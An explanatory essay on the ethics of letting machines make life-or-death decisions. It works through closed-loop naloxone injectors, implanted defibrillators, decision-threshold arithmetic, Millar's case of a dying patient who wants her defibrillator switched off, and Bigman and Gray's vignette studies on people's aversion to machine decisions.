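# Handing life-or-death decisions to machines when the decision is morally justified

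## What it means to let a machine decide about life and death

Machine ethics is the study of how machines that act without supervision ought to behave, and of which decisions people should hand over to them. Its most serious cases concern life and death, such as who gets a scarce drug, when life support stops, and whom a weapon strikes. Some machines already act in life-or-death cases without human approval, for example implanted devices that shock a failing heart. Much of the debate is about machines that make mistakes. It is harder to say whether handing over the decision is wrong when the machine gets it right, because any objection must then rest on something other than error.

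Three versions of an invented case illustrate most of the difficulty. A hospital patient lies beside a monitor and a pump holding one dose of an emergency drug. Software reads the monitor and can start the pump by itself.

In the first version, the patient is unconscious and will die within minutes without the drug. No doctor can reach her in time, and her family and her records leave little doubt that she would want it. The machine injects the drug, and she survives.

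In the second version, the patient is awake. The drug would work just as well, but he refuses it, understanding that he will die without it.

In the third case, two patients are unconscious and there is still only one dose. The patient who doesn't get it will die. Doctors call this kind of choice triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when they cannot treat everyone at once.

### Carrying out, advising and deciding

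People delegate a decision to a machine when it chooses and acts without a person approving that particular decision. A pump that delivers the dose a doctor ordered only carries out the doctor's decision, and software that recommends a dose for a doctor to approve only advises.

MYCIN, a program of the 1970s, advised physicians on which drugs to use for bacterial infections, but the physician still chose the treatment. The philosopher James Moor explained in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that MYCIN applied more than 200 if-then rules to the physician's answers about laboratory results, allergies and the like, and could display the rules behind its conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

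The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes US doctors use to describe their services, distinguishes three levels of "autonomous" software in its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must accept or reject. Level II software acts unless someone stops it, and must leave a reasonable opportunity to do so, for instance by sounding an alert. Level III software starts treatment and continues until someone intervenes. Level I software only advises, despite being called autonomous. Levels II and III both involve delegation, because treatment goes ahead if the doctor does nothing. For an unconscious patient, the difference between Levels II and III may be very small, because a doctor who receives the alert three floors away may be unable to intervene in time.

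Moor argued, against people who would deny it, that a machine can make decisions. He distinguished a narrow sense of deciding, which is just arriving at a choice, even by a coin toss, from a broad sense that includes examining and weighing the options. His example of the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games. Moor did not think deciding required consciousness, since drivers in heavy traffic make many complex decisions without noticing. He also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. The software may have the ability, but it has the power only because someone connected it to the pump.

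Saying "the machine decided" can still mislead. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. People had chosen the size of the cut and the seniority rule.

The same goes for the injection. Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that the patient needs the drug, a needed dose does an amount of good *B*, and a needless one does an amount of harm *H*. Injecting has the better expected result when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the designers judge that a needed dose does ten times as much good as a needless one does harm, the pump should inject when *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If they judge that it does only twice as much good, the threshold rises to about 33%. The machine calculates *p* at the bedside,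 but people chose the ratio of *B* to *H* long before, perhaps without considering a patient like this one.

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, write that a person can have a motive of their own for behaving ethically, whereas a machine's motive comes from its designers, its users and the regulators. Moor thought computers might one day make a wide range of decisions but should never decide our basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that this boundary cannot hold, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. The threshold supports Johnson up to a point, since no value-free number could replace it. Moor could answer that people still choose the number. That seems right for a threshold that someone wrote down, but it is less convincing for software that has learned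 when to inject from thousands of past cases. There the ratio is implicit in the cases and in how the developers penalised errors, and possibly nobody has ever looked at it.

### Three senses of "morally justified"

People call a decision justified because it turned out well, because it was the right choice on the evidence, or because someone made the right choice for the right reasons. A decision can meet some of these standards without meeting all of them, though it is easy to assume that it meets all three when the machine saves the unconscious patient.

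The encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) gives the example of a rescuer who pulls an infant from a pond, and the infant grows up to be the next Hitler. The rescue causes terrible harm, but few would say the rescuer should have let the infant drown. In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) describes a doctor whose evidence indicates that treatment A will cure a dying patient and treatment B will kill him, when in fact A will kill him and B will cure him. Objectivists think that what we ought to do depends on all the facts, so they must say she ought to give B, while perspectivists say A because they think it depends on what the agent believes or has evidence for.

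The best-known argument against objectivism comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. In his example, a physician named Jill is treating a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She knows that A is not the best choice given all the facts, yet surely she ought to give it. Objectivists often reply that giving A is only what would spare her blame, and that what she *ought* to do is a separate matter. Kiesewetter objects that this leaves Jill with no "ought" to guide her to the one reasonable choice.

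The example does not persuade everyone. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, notes that the philosopher Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and insisted that the right act is the one that is in fact best. Mason herself holds that the right act depends on the evidence, as judged by a reasonable agent, meaning someone with reasonable beliefs, reasonable probability estimates and a reasonable grasp of what matters.

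With machines there is a practical reason to side with her. A programmer can only write, or train, a rule that runs on readings and probabilities, not one that says "give whichever drug will in fact cure". So a morally justified decision, in the sense that matters most for delegation, is one that is right given what could be known when the machine or person made it, whatever happened afterwards. If the unconscious patient has an allergy that nobody could have discovered, and the drug kills her, the injection was still justified. If a loose wire starts the pump and happens to save her, the outcome is good, but nobody made a justified decision.

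"What could be known" depends on whether a machine or a person is deciding. Suppose the patient wears a wristband that warns of the allergy, and the machine has no camera. The injection was right given the machine's readings, but a nurse would have seen the band. The fault seems to lie with the people who delegated the decision to a machine that could not see wristbands, rather than with the machine's choice, which was sound on the evidence it had.

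The remaining issue is whether the decision is made for the right reasons. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for trade. He does the right thing but earns little moral credit for it. Imagine that the pump's manufacturer set it to inject at the first sign of collapse because the hospital can bill for every dose. The unconscious patient gets the drug she needs, and the evidence supported giving it, but her need played no part in the manufacturer's thinking. Even if billing and need always coincided, so that every injection was correct, many philosophers would call the correctness an accident. Whether software can act for reasons at all is also disputed, most forcefully by critics of autonomous weapons.

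### Consequences, duties and the four principles

That leaves open what makes a choice right, and moral theories disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences or on those of something related to it, such as a general rule. Deontologists judge an act by duties and rights that good results do not simply outweigh. Consequentialists and deontologists both approve of injecting the unconscious patient, but they are likely to disagree about the man who refuses. A consequentialist has to weigh his life against his distress and the loss of trust if hospitals start to override refusals, and could decide either way. For most deontologists, his refusal is decisive.

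Doctors more often use four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Autonomy is the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment. Beneficence means doing the patient good, and non-maleficence means not doing harm. Justice is the fair distribution of treatment among patients. Beneficence and autonomy support the same decision for the unconscious patient, as far as anyone can tell what she would want, but they conflict for the man who refuses treatment. When there are two patients and one dose, beneficence favours treating both, which is impossible, so the choice between them has to rest on justice. The principles have no fixed ranking, so anyone who wants a machine to apply them must supply one, or a way to work one out in each case.

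### Right, permissible and accepted

Writers on the subject often fail to separate whether a decision was right, whether a machine may make it, and whether people will accept it. A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Moor quotes, distinguished the first two. He granted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in a courtroom or a psychiatric clinic, but held that people ought not to give them such tasks, because the basis of the decision would always be one that no human being should accept. Moor thought this confused a lack of information with a lack of competence, because a physician from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone within it. But Moor did not think competence was enough. He considered three rules that would limit computers, and rejected each because following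 it could make things worse. The first would bar computers from decisions that people want to make, so people would die if the computer were a far better diagnostician. The second would bar them from decisions that people make more competently, even where the work is so dangerous or dull that sparing people from it is worth some loss of skill. The third would bar them from decisions that people cannot override, but Moor imagined self-driving cars whose accident rate soared whenever passengers took over. His test throughout was whether using the machine would better serve human values. This test is largely consequentialist, and someone who thinks that the refusing patient has a right to deal with a human being will not accept it.

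Whether people accept a machine's decision doesn't depend only on whether the decision is right. According to Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, several policy reports propose that a driverless car should at least be provably safer than the average human driver before it goes on the road. But in a representative sample of US drivers, the median respondent believed they were among the best 25%, and the sample demanded a level of safety far above that of the actual average driver. A car that drives somewhat better than the average person could therefore make the right decision in traffic and meet the proposed standard, yet still attract few passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues also report that people are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does, so a wrong decision may meet less resistance because a machine made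 it.

### How a vignette experiment works

Most of the evidence on acceptance comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write several versions of a short story that differ in one detail, randomly assign participants to the versions, and ask everyone to rate what happened. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference between their ratings must come from the changed detail.

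A study of medical decisions that involved no machines illustrates the method. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a series of 15 medical cases, some of which were identical except for the ending. Many of the students said they remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore gave each of 692 people only one version of one case. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Counting only years of life, he would live an average of 13.8 more years with the operation (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it. Either he or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation either succeeds or fails.

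Participants rated the physician's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). It scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, though the odds were the same in both stories. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96). Experienced anaesthesiologists showed a similar pattern in a study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. They were about 30% more likely to judge identical care substandard when the injury was severe and permanent. Anyone who compares reactions to a human and a machine therefore has to keep the outcome the same, or the ratings will partly measure luck.

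Ratings also depended on who made the decision. When the operation failed, the patient's decision scored 0.90, twice as high as the physician's. Of the participants who read about the physician's failed decision, 29 raised ethical concerns when explaining their rating, while none did when the patient had decided. The story never mentions consent, and some readers may have assumed that the physician decided without consulting the patient.

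To study how people judge machines, researchers replace "physician" with "robot" or "computer" and keep the rest of the story the same. Participants rate how acceptable it is for the agent to make the decision. This score is called a permissibility rating, and a difference between the ratings for the human and machine versions is called an asymmetry effect. Answers depend a lot on how the question is worded. Bonnefon and colleagues note that people may give one answer when asked what a driverless car should do in a dilemma and another when asked which car they would want to ride in.

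## Devices that inject or shock a patient without asking anyone

The hospital pump is hypothetical, but surgeons have been implanting defibrillators, which shock a heart out of a deadly rhythm, since 1980. Engineers are now developing a similar device that detects an opioid overdose and injects naloxone, the antidote. Both are closed-loop devices, meaning their sensors trigger treatment without anyone's approval. People who accept these devices delegate a life-or-death decision to a machine, yet few critics object on moral grounds.

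### Naloxone for people who overdose alone

Opioids kill by suppressing breathing. Naloxone blocks the receptors they act on and can restore normal breathing within minutes, but someone has to give it. *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system* (Chan, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that up to 52% of fatal overdoses happen when the person is alone. There is also little time to act. *Implantable device detects opioid overdose and automatically administers naloxone in animal trials* (Scimex) gives three minutes for permanent brain damage and four to six for death.

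Chan and colleagues, at the University of Washington, built an injector that sticks to the abdomen. Two motion sensors detect breathing and larger movements, and every five seconds a processor adds up the movement along six axes. If all six totals stay below a threshold for three five-second periods in a row, a small motor presses the button of a commercial injector. Any movement restarts the count. The researchers chose 15 seconds because their volunteers would have to hold their breath that long. For real use they suggest 30 seconds. In their earlier work, overdoses that needed resuscitation often followed pauses in breathing of at least 30 seconds, while several people paused for about 10 seconds without overdosing.

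The researchers tested the sensing and the injecting separately. At a supervised injection site in Vancouver, 25 people wore the sensors while injecting their own opioids. The estimated breathing rate was off by 1.7 breaths a minute on average. Two people stopped breathing for a while, but nobody overdosed. The researchers gave no naloxone there, because an unneeded dose can bring on withdrawal. In a hospital, healthy volunteers imitated an overdose by holding their breath. The needle did not reliably penetrate the skin of the first two. Once the team attached the device to firmer, flatter skin, it injected all 18 others, on average 19 seconds after they stopped breathing, and never at the wrong moment. That is good evidence that the mechanism works, but a few hours with people sitting in a laboratory are not enough to estimate how often the device would misfire over months of ordinary life.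 The injector also took nine minutes to deliver its full dose, which is too slow for someone who may die in six. The researchers expect later versions to be faster.

A team at MIT and Brigham and Women's Hospital built iSOS, a device implanted under the skin. It is about the size of a stick of gum and measures heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, according to MIT News (*An implantable sensor could reverse opioid overdoses*). The researchers recorded how these signals change when an animal overdoses on fentanyl. Heart rate dropped first, and breathing slowed soon afterwards. The team used this pattern to set the trigger and to distinguish an overdose from sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. The implant releases its naloxone in about ten seconds. Scimex reports that it revived 24 of 25 overdosed pigs within 3.2 minutes.

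*An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* (Ciatti, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues, 2024) describes a rival implant, the Naloximeter. An optical sensor shines red and infrared light into the tissue to measure its oxygen. Every ten seconds, the software checks the oxygen level, how fast it is falling, changes in the light signal and whether the wearer is moving. If all four tests stay positive for 30 seconds, a warning appears on the wearer's phone. If the wearer seems to be asleep, the software waits 60 seconds instead, because sleep apnoea also lowers oxygen. If the wearer does not respond to the warning within ten seconds, the implant delivers naloxone and the phone alerts emergency services.

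That ten-second window makes the Naloximeter resemble Level II software on the American Medical Association's scale, while the Washington injector, which gives no warning, is closer to Level III. The Naloximeter treats the patient if the warning goes unanswered. This makes sense if the most likely reason for not answering is that the patient is unconscious, though a patient who had left the phone in another room would also be treated.

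In rats, the Naloximeter cut the average recovery time from 23 minutes to 4.5. In a freely moving pig, it triggered 65 seconds after the fentanyl, and the animal's oxygen was back to normal within ten minutes. Another pig had a version that released naloxone under the skin instead of into a vein. The software triggered the dose on time, but little of the drug reached the blood, probably because of scar tissue around the implant, and the researchers had to rescue the animal by hand. In a healthy pig, the sensor recorded several spells of low oxygen over 24 hours, but none led to a warning. Ciatti and colleagues say they still need to study false alarms in humans.

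All three devices infer an overdose from its effects on the body. The patch described in *A Fentanyl‐Responsive Microneedle Patch for Harm Reduction* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) detects the drug itself. Its tiny needles contain particles full of naloxone, and strands of DNA close the particles' pores. Fentanyl binds to the strands and opens the pores, and more fentanyl releases more naloxone. The patch has no software, so its chemistry alone determines the response. Zhao and colleagues call it an "autonomous bystander" and argue that it could act before breathing fails. But Popular Science explains in *First-of-its-kind implant detects and treats opioid overdoses* that most designers measure vital signs instead because an amount that would kill a first-time user may barely affect someone who has taken opioids for years. The patch might therefore give a daily user naloxone after an ordinary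 dose, when there is no emergency.

None of these projects has reported reversing a real overdose in a person. *A small patch could save lives from fentanyl overdoses* (Dickens, 2026) reported in October that the Virginia Tech team had tested its patch in mice and that human use was at least four years away. In 2024 the MIT team hoped to start human tests within three to five years. The US National Institutes of Health funds another device, A2D2, but in June 2026 Find Trial's *Development of a device to automatically deliver antidotes for opioid overdose* still listed it as a research project, not a trial that enrols patients.

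### How a defibrillator decides to shock

Defibrillators have a much longer record. They mainly treat ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and which kills within minutes. They also treat ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers and can turn into fibrillation. These rhythms can be hard to identify because a heart may also race when the patient is running or has a less dangerous disturbance in the upper chambers.

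An implanted defibrillator first checks the heart rate. *Arrhythmic episodes in patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator* describes settings for patients who have not yet had a dangerous rhythm. With these settings, the device detects fibrillation when 30 of the last 40 intervals between beats are shorter than 320 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 188 beats a minute. Other algorithms can withhold the shock. One compares the timing of the upper and lower chambers to find where the rhythm starts, and another compares the shape of each beat with the patient's normal beat. The device also checks for electrical noise from a damaged wire and for beats counted twice. After its capacitor has charged, it confirms that the fast rhythm is still present before delivering the shock.

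When the heart rate is less extreme, the device waits longer and treats the patient more gently. In the trial *Early substrate-based catheter ablation vs. antiarrhythmic drug therapy for ventricular tachyarrhythmias*, doctors set the fibrillation threshold at 240 beats a minute. Between 170 and 240, the device waited 30 seconds and then tried rapid pacing, a series of small pulses that can end a tachycardia without a painful shock. Between 140 and 170, it only recorded the rhythm. The older devices described in *T-wave loop area from a pre-implant 12-lead ECG* identified a tachycardia and began treatment after only 2.5 to 5 seconds above 170 beats a minute.

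Large trials established that defibrillators save lives. The AVID trial (1997) compared them with drugs in 1,016 patients, most of whom had survived fibrillation or a severe tachycardia. After three years, 75% of the patients with defibrillators were alive, compared with 64% of those on drugs. SCD-HeFT (2005) enrolled 2,521 people with heart failure. Over a median of nearly four years, 22% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 29% of those on a placebo. The benefit may be smaller now, since *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* notes that deaths and shocks are considerably rarer than in those trials. Only one in eight of that study's patients had an appropriate shock over a median of more than four years.

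Unneeded shocks have also become rarer. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that 13% of 719 patients in the MADIT II trial had at least one within two years. *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation* puts the rate with modern settings below 10% a year. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* found that a newer defibrillator, whose wire runs outside the heart and veins, gave 9.8% of patients an unneeded shock in the first year. The manufacturer then added an algorithm to screen out signals from the heart's upper chambers, and the registry study *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* found a rate of 7.1%. The algorithm may not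 explain the whole drop, since doctors had also gained experience with the device.

Children do worse than adults with implanted defibrillators. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that 22% of patients had an unneeded shock, some of them because exercise had raised their heart rate. When doctors raised the heart-rate threshold for a shock and lengthened the detection time, unneeded shocks fell quickly, and the devices still caught the life-threatening rhythms.

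These shocks harm patients. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes them as highly distressing and often traumatic. In MADIT II, patients who received a shock were twice as likely to die as those who did not, though existing heart conditions probably explain part of the difference.

### When an alarm justifies acting

The rule for the hospital pump applies to both devices. Each should act when *p*, the probability of a real emergency, is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the benefit of a needed treatment and *H* is the harm of a needless one. The rule does not determine *p*, which can be small even when the device is accurate.

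Take an invented naloxone device that raises the alarm in 95% of overdoses (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 99% of cases where there is no overdose (its specificity). Suppose there is a real overdose in one of every 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 overdoses, and the device will raise the alarm for 95 of them. It will also raise the alarm in 1% of the other 99,900 checks, which makes 999 false alarms. After an alarm, then,

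*p* = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%.

If *B* is 100 and a needless injection does 1 unit of harm (*H* = 1), the threshold is 1/101, about 1%, and the device should inject. With 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20/120, about 17%, and the device should not inject, even though the sensors, the software and the patient's condition are the same. The answer changes from inject to don't inject when *H* passes about 9.5.

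This device would give about 10.5 needless injections for every needed one. Someone who sets *H* at 1 would accept up to 100 needless injections to reverse one overdose, while someone who sets it at 20 would accept at most five.

Real detectors are about as accurate as the invented one. *Digital biomarker applications across the spectrum of opioid use disorder* describes a phone that uses its speaker and microphone as sonar to track chest movement. It detected opioid-induced pauses in breathing with 96% sensitivity and 98% specificity. At that accuracy, if one check in 1,000 took place during a real emergency, *p* after an alarm would be only 4.6%.

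Designers can raise *p* by waiting for more evidence. The Naloximeter evaluates its readings 8,640 times a day, so if each evaluation could trigger a dose by itself, a 1% error rate would mean about 86 false alarms daily. If the invented device's errors were independent, two alarms in a row would raise *p* from 8.7% to about 90%. They are unlikely to be independent, because an episode of sleep apnoea that causes one false alarm may well cause the next. Waiting also reduces *B*, because the brain goes without oxygen in the meantime. Designers can also reduce *H*, as cardiologists do when they program a defibrillator to try pacing before it shocks.

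The right threshold also depends on who wears the device. Ciatti and colleagues intend theirs for people who have recently stopped taking opioids, whose risk of a fatal overdose is 10 to 16 times higher in the first months afterwards. If emergencies were ten times as common in the invented example, *p* would rise to 49%, and injecting would be justified even with *H* at 20. A needless dose would also harm these people less, because someone no longer dependent on opioids would have little withdrawal. For a person who injects opioids every day, the harm can be severe. Roth, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Shoulder-Mounted Wearable Sensor Prototype Designed to Detect Opioid-Related Overdose*, list pain, agitation, anxiety and vomiting. They add that dealers increasingly mix fentanyl with veterinary sedatives that naloxone does not reverse, which also reduces *B*.

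As with the pump, people have to decide in advance how many bouts of withdrawal it is worth inflicting to save one life. Engineers' measurements of sensitivity and specificity and researchers' estimates of how common overdoses are can't settle that question. Cardiologists made a similar judgement when they lengthened the detection time from a few seconds to 30, accepting slightly later treatment for some patients in return for fewer needless shocks for others.

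### Why few people object

Four features of these devices seem to explain the lack of protest. The patient agreed to the device beforehand. There are only seconds or minutes to act, so the realistic alternative is usually no treatment rather than a doctor's decision. The device treats only one patient, and nobody else loses anything when it does. Everyone involved wants her to survive. Unlike a machine that overrides a healthy operator, the device takes no decision away from an unconscious patient, because she cannot make one at that moment.

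People who might wear naloxone devices object mostly to mistakes and their consequences. Roth and colleagues asked 23 people who inject drugs to wear a shoulder sensor for a week and interviewed 16 of them. They generally preferred a device that calls for help to one that injects automatically, because an injection after a false alarm could put them into withdrawal. One man said, "That machine doesn't know for sure." In the terms of the rule, he doubted that *p* was high enough. One woman took the opposite view and said that being sick was the last of her worries, meaning she thought *H* was small compared with her life. Others worried that an automatic emergency call would bring the police.

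Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable survey, in which 76% of 97 people with a history of opioid use were willing to wear a device that detects and reverses an overdose. The two results may be compatible, since a person can be willing to wear an automatic injector and still prefer an alarm when offered one. For *Acceptability and usability of a respiratory biosensor for drug overdose detection* (2026), Hnízdilová, Radley and colleagues interviewed 21 people in Dundee who had worn a chest sensor designed to alert helpers. The interviewees found it acceptable, often because they had nearly died themselves or had lost friends and relatives. All of these people had volunteered for studies of overdose devices, so they may be more favourable than others who use drugs. Still, nobody in Roth and colleagues' published interviews says that a machine should not make such decisions.

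### The defibrillator that keeps shocking

A case by the philosopher Jason Millar has only two of the four features. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), he imagines Jane, whose defibrillator has saved her life twice in almost ten years. She is now dying of pancreatic cancer, and has asked her doctors not to restart her heart if it stops and to switch off the defibrillator so that it will not shock her as she dies. Patients often compare a shock to a kick in the chest from a horse. Her doctors agree not to resuscitate her, but the physician in charge of the defibrillator refuses to switch it off because he thinks this would amount to assisted suicide.

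There is still one patient, and the device still has only seconds to act. But Jane has withdrawn her consent and no longer shares the goal that the device serves. Most people would now object to the shock, which suggests that speed alone does not justify it. Consent and an agreed goal matter more, though we can't tell from Jane's case how much each one matters, because she loses both at once. The case of the unconscious patient beside the pump partly helps to separate them. She had agreed to nothing in advance, yet the injection seems acceptable because there is little doubt about what she would want.

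If Jane's heart goes into fibrillation, the defibrillator may identify the rhythm correctly, so that *p* is close to 1. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* gives the usual definition of an appropriate shock, which is one that responds to a ventricular rhythm that meets the programmed criteria. A shock that Jane had refused would therefore go into her medical records as appropriate. The error is in *B*, not *p*. If restarting her heart does her no good, *B* is zero and the threshold is *H*/*H*, or 1, so no alarm could justify a shock. If a few more hours of dying would be worse for her than death, *B* is negative and the case against the shock is even stronger. For most deontologists, Jane's refusal is decisive without the arithmetic, like that of the man who refuses the pump's drug.

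Professional opinion is against Jane's physician. In a 2010 consensus statement, the Heart Rhythm Society, which represents heart rhythm specialists, held that switching off a defibrillator at a patient's request is neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia. It also said that a doctor who objects on grounds of conscience should find a colleague willing to do it. A clinician can switch off the shocks without surgery by changing the device's settings from outside the body. On most models, a magnet held over the chest also suspends the shocks for as long as it stays there.

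### Who should choose the settings

Millar concludes from Jane's case and several others that users should settle the hard moral questions their devices raise, or at least have a say in them. He argues that such questions have no objectively right answer, and that medicine leaves these choices to the person whose life they affect. Doctors once made end-of-life decisions for their patients, but the profession came to reject this as paternalism. In Millar's view, a designer who builds one answer into a device without asking the user does the same.

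Jane's case is an awkward example for an argument about designers, since the person stopping her is a physician. But she depends on her doctor because designers decided that permanent deactivation would require a clinician's equipment. They had a good reason, as this requirement protects most patients. If patients could easily switch off their own defibrillators, some would do it by accident or in a moment of despair that they would later regret, and an attacker might switch one off too.

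Millar also applies the argument to a driverless car. A child trips and falls at the entrance to a narrow tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. In his article for The Conversation, he calls this an end-of-life decision for the person in the car and compares it to a cancer patient's choice about chemotherapy. The comparison is weak because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who tells the car to drive on chooses the child's death. In an online poll that Millar cites, 77% of participants said engineers lacked the moral authority to decide what the car does. But they were almost evenly divided on whether users or policymakers should decide, so the poll supports only half of his conclusion. He warns against reading too much into such polls. His argument is much stronger for defibrillators and naloxone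 devices, where the user's own life is at stake.

Some defibrillator settings have to be standard. In 2015, an international group of heart specialists issued 32 recommendations on programming and testing defibrillators. An appendix translated them into settings for each manufacturer's devices, according to *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020). Few patients could say whether their defibrillator should wait for 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40, and a bad guess could kill them. Unneeded shocks among children fell because doctors followed the evidence on such settings, and asking each family to choose a number probably wouldn't have achieved this.

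Millar accepts part of this reply. He points out that once a patient has consented to a course of treatment, a nurse can give many drugs without asking about each one, if she keeps to the accepted standard of care. She must ask again only when the course of treatment changes. He also expects ethicists to develop standard procedures for common design problems, such as the on/off switch of an implanted device.

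The threshold rule suggests how to divide decisions between the wearer and the designers and doctors. Estimating *p* is a technical matter, and wearers can get it badly wrong. Some of the people in Dundee thought they were less likely to overdose than others who used drugs, because they used clean needles or considered themselves more careful. Designers and doctors should therefore settle how the device recognises an emergency. But how bad withdrawal is compared with the risk of death, or whether a few more weeks of life are worth a painful shock, depends on what the wearer cares about, and the designer has no special authority on that.

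The division is imperfect because one setting can affect both. A longer wait before injecting makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes the treatment less likely to work. A doctor could still offer a wearer two or three tested settings and explain the risk of needless injections and missed overdoses with each. The people Roth and colleagues interviewed wanted to make a similar choice themselves. Some would choose an automatic call to the emergency services, and others a message to a friend.

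A wearer who chooses the alarm over the injection may die of an overdose that the injection would have reversed. Millar would have to accept that, as doctors do when a patient refuses chemotherapy. It is easier to accept if the wearer knew the odds and could change the setting later. Jane agreed to her defibrillator almost ten years before she was dying. Its sensors measure only her heartbeat and cannot detect that she has changed her mind, so someone has to ask her and then reprogram the device.

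## A computer that decides on surgery for an injured child

People seem to accept implanted defibrillators largely because the patient agreed to the device beforehand and no doctor could act in time. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) tested a case with neither feature. A car has hit a child called Jason, who is stable but faces permanent paralysis from a damaged spinal cord. A new operation could repair the damage but has a 5% chance of killing him. It has to happen soon, and nobody can reach his parents. Some participants read that a doctor, Dr. Jones, decides to operate. Others read that an autonomous computer system called HealthComp, which works from statistics, decides to operate.

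### Ratings after a success and after a death

Participants then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for the doctor or computer to make these decisions, that the doctor or computer should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the score for the last statement and combined all three into a permissibility rating, on which 3 is neutral.

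When Jason recovered, readers rated HealthComp 2.71 on average and Dr. Jones 3.43. When he died, the ratings were 1.91 and 2.81. A little over 100 people read each version. They rated the doctor higher even when the computer had made the same choice and Jason had recovered. This was one of the first direct tests of whether a good outcome makes a machine's decision acceptable.

The difference between 1.91 and 2.71 may not be due only to HealthComp saving Jason, because the two stories also differed in their details about compassion. In the version where he dies, participants read that HealthComp had no compassion and that Dr. Jones had plenty. Bigman and Gray left this out of the version where he survives.

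One of their drone studies gives a cleaner comparison because it described the deciders the same way for both outcomes. A military computer called CompNet, or a colonel, fires a missile at a terrorist in a crowded suburb. The missile either kills him and slightly injures a few civilians, or misses him and kills four children. Success raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08, and the increase did not differ reliably between the computer and the colonel. Even the successful strike hurt bystanders, so Jason's full recovery is the better example of a good outcome.

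Bigman and Gray found an asymmetry effect in every story they tried, but its size varied a lot.

| Decision | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| The same strike, compassion not mentioned | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.12 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |
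| Surgery, Jason dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Surgery, Jason recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |
| Surgery, with the decider's success rate stated | 2.49 | 2.94 | 0.45 |

An assumption that the machine would decide badly can't explain the gap when Jason recovers, though participants may have made that assumption in the driving and parole stories, which gave no outcome. The two versions of the failed strike suggest that calling a computer heartless makes little difference, presumably because people already think computers are heartless.

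### Choosing between the computer and the doctor

In another study, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery. Of these, 64 chose Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and only 4 chose HealthComp. However, giving the computer an advisory role did not help in later experiments about ending life support.

Success rates had a much larger effect, at least when people could compare them. Of the participants who read that HealthComp and Dr. Jones both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose HealthComp. The share was 72% when HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. Most people will apparently hand the decision to a machine if it is clearly better. The other 28% chose the doctor, although at those rates 20 more children in every 100 would have a bad outcome.

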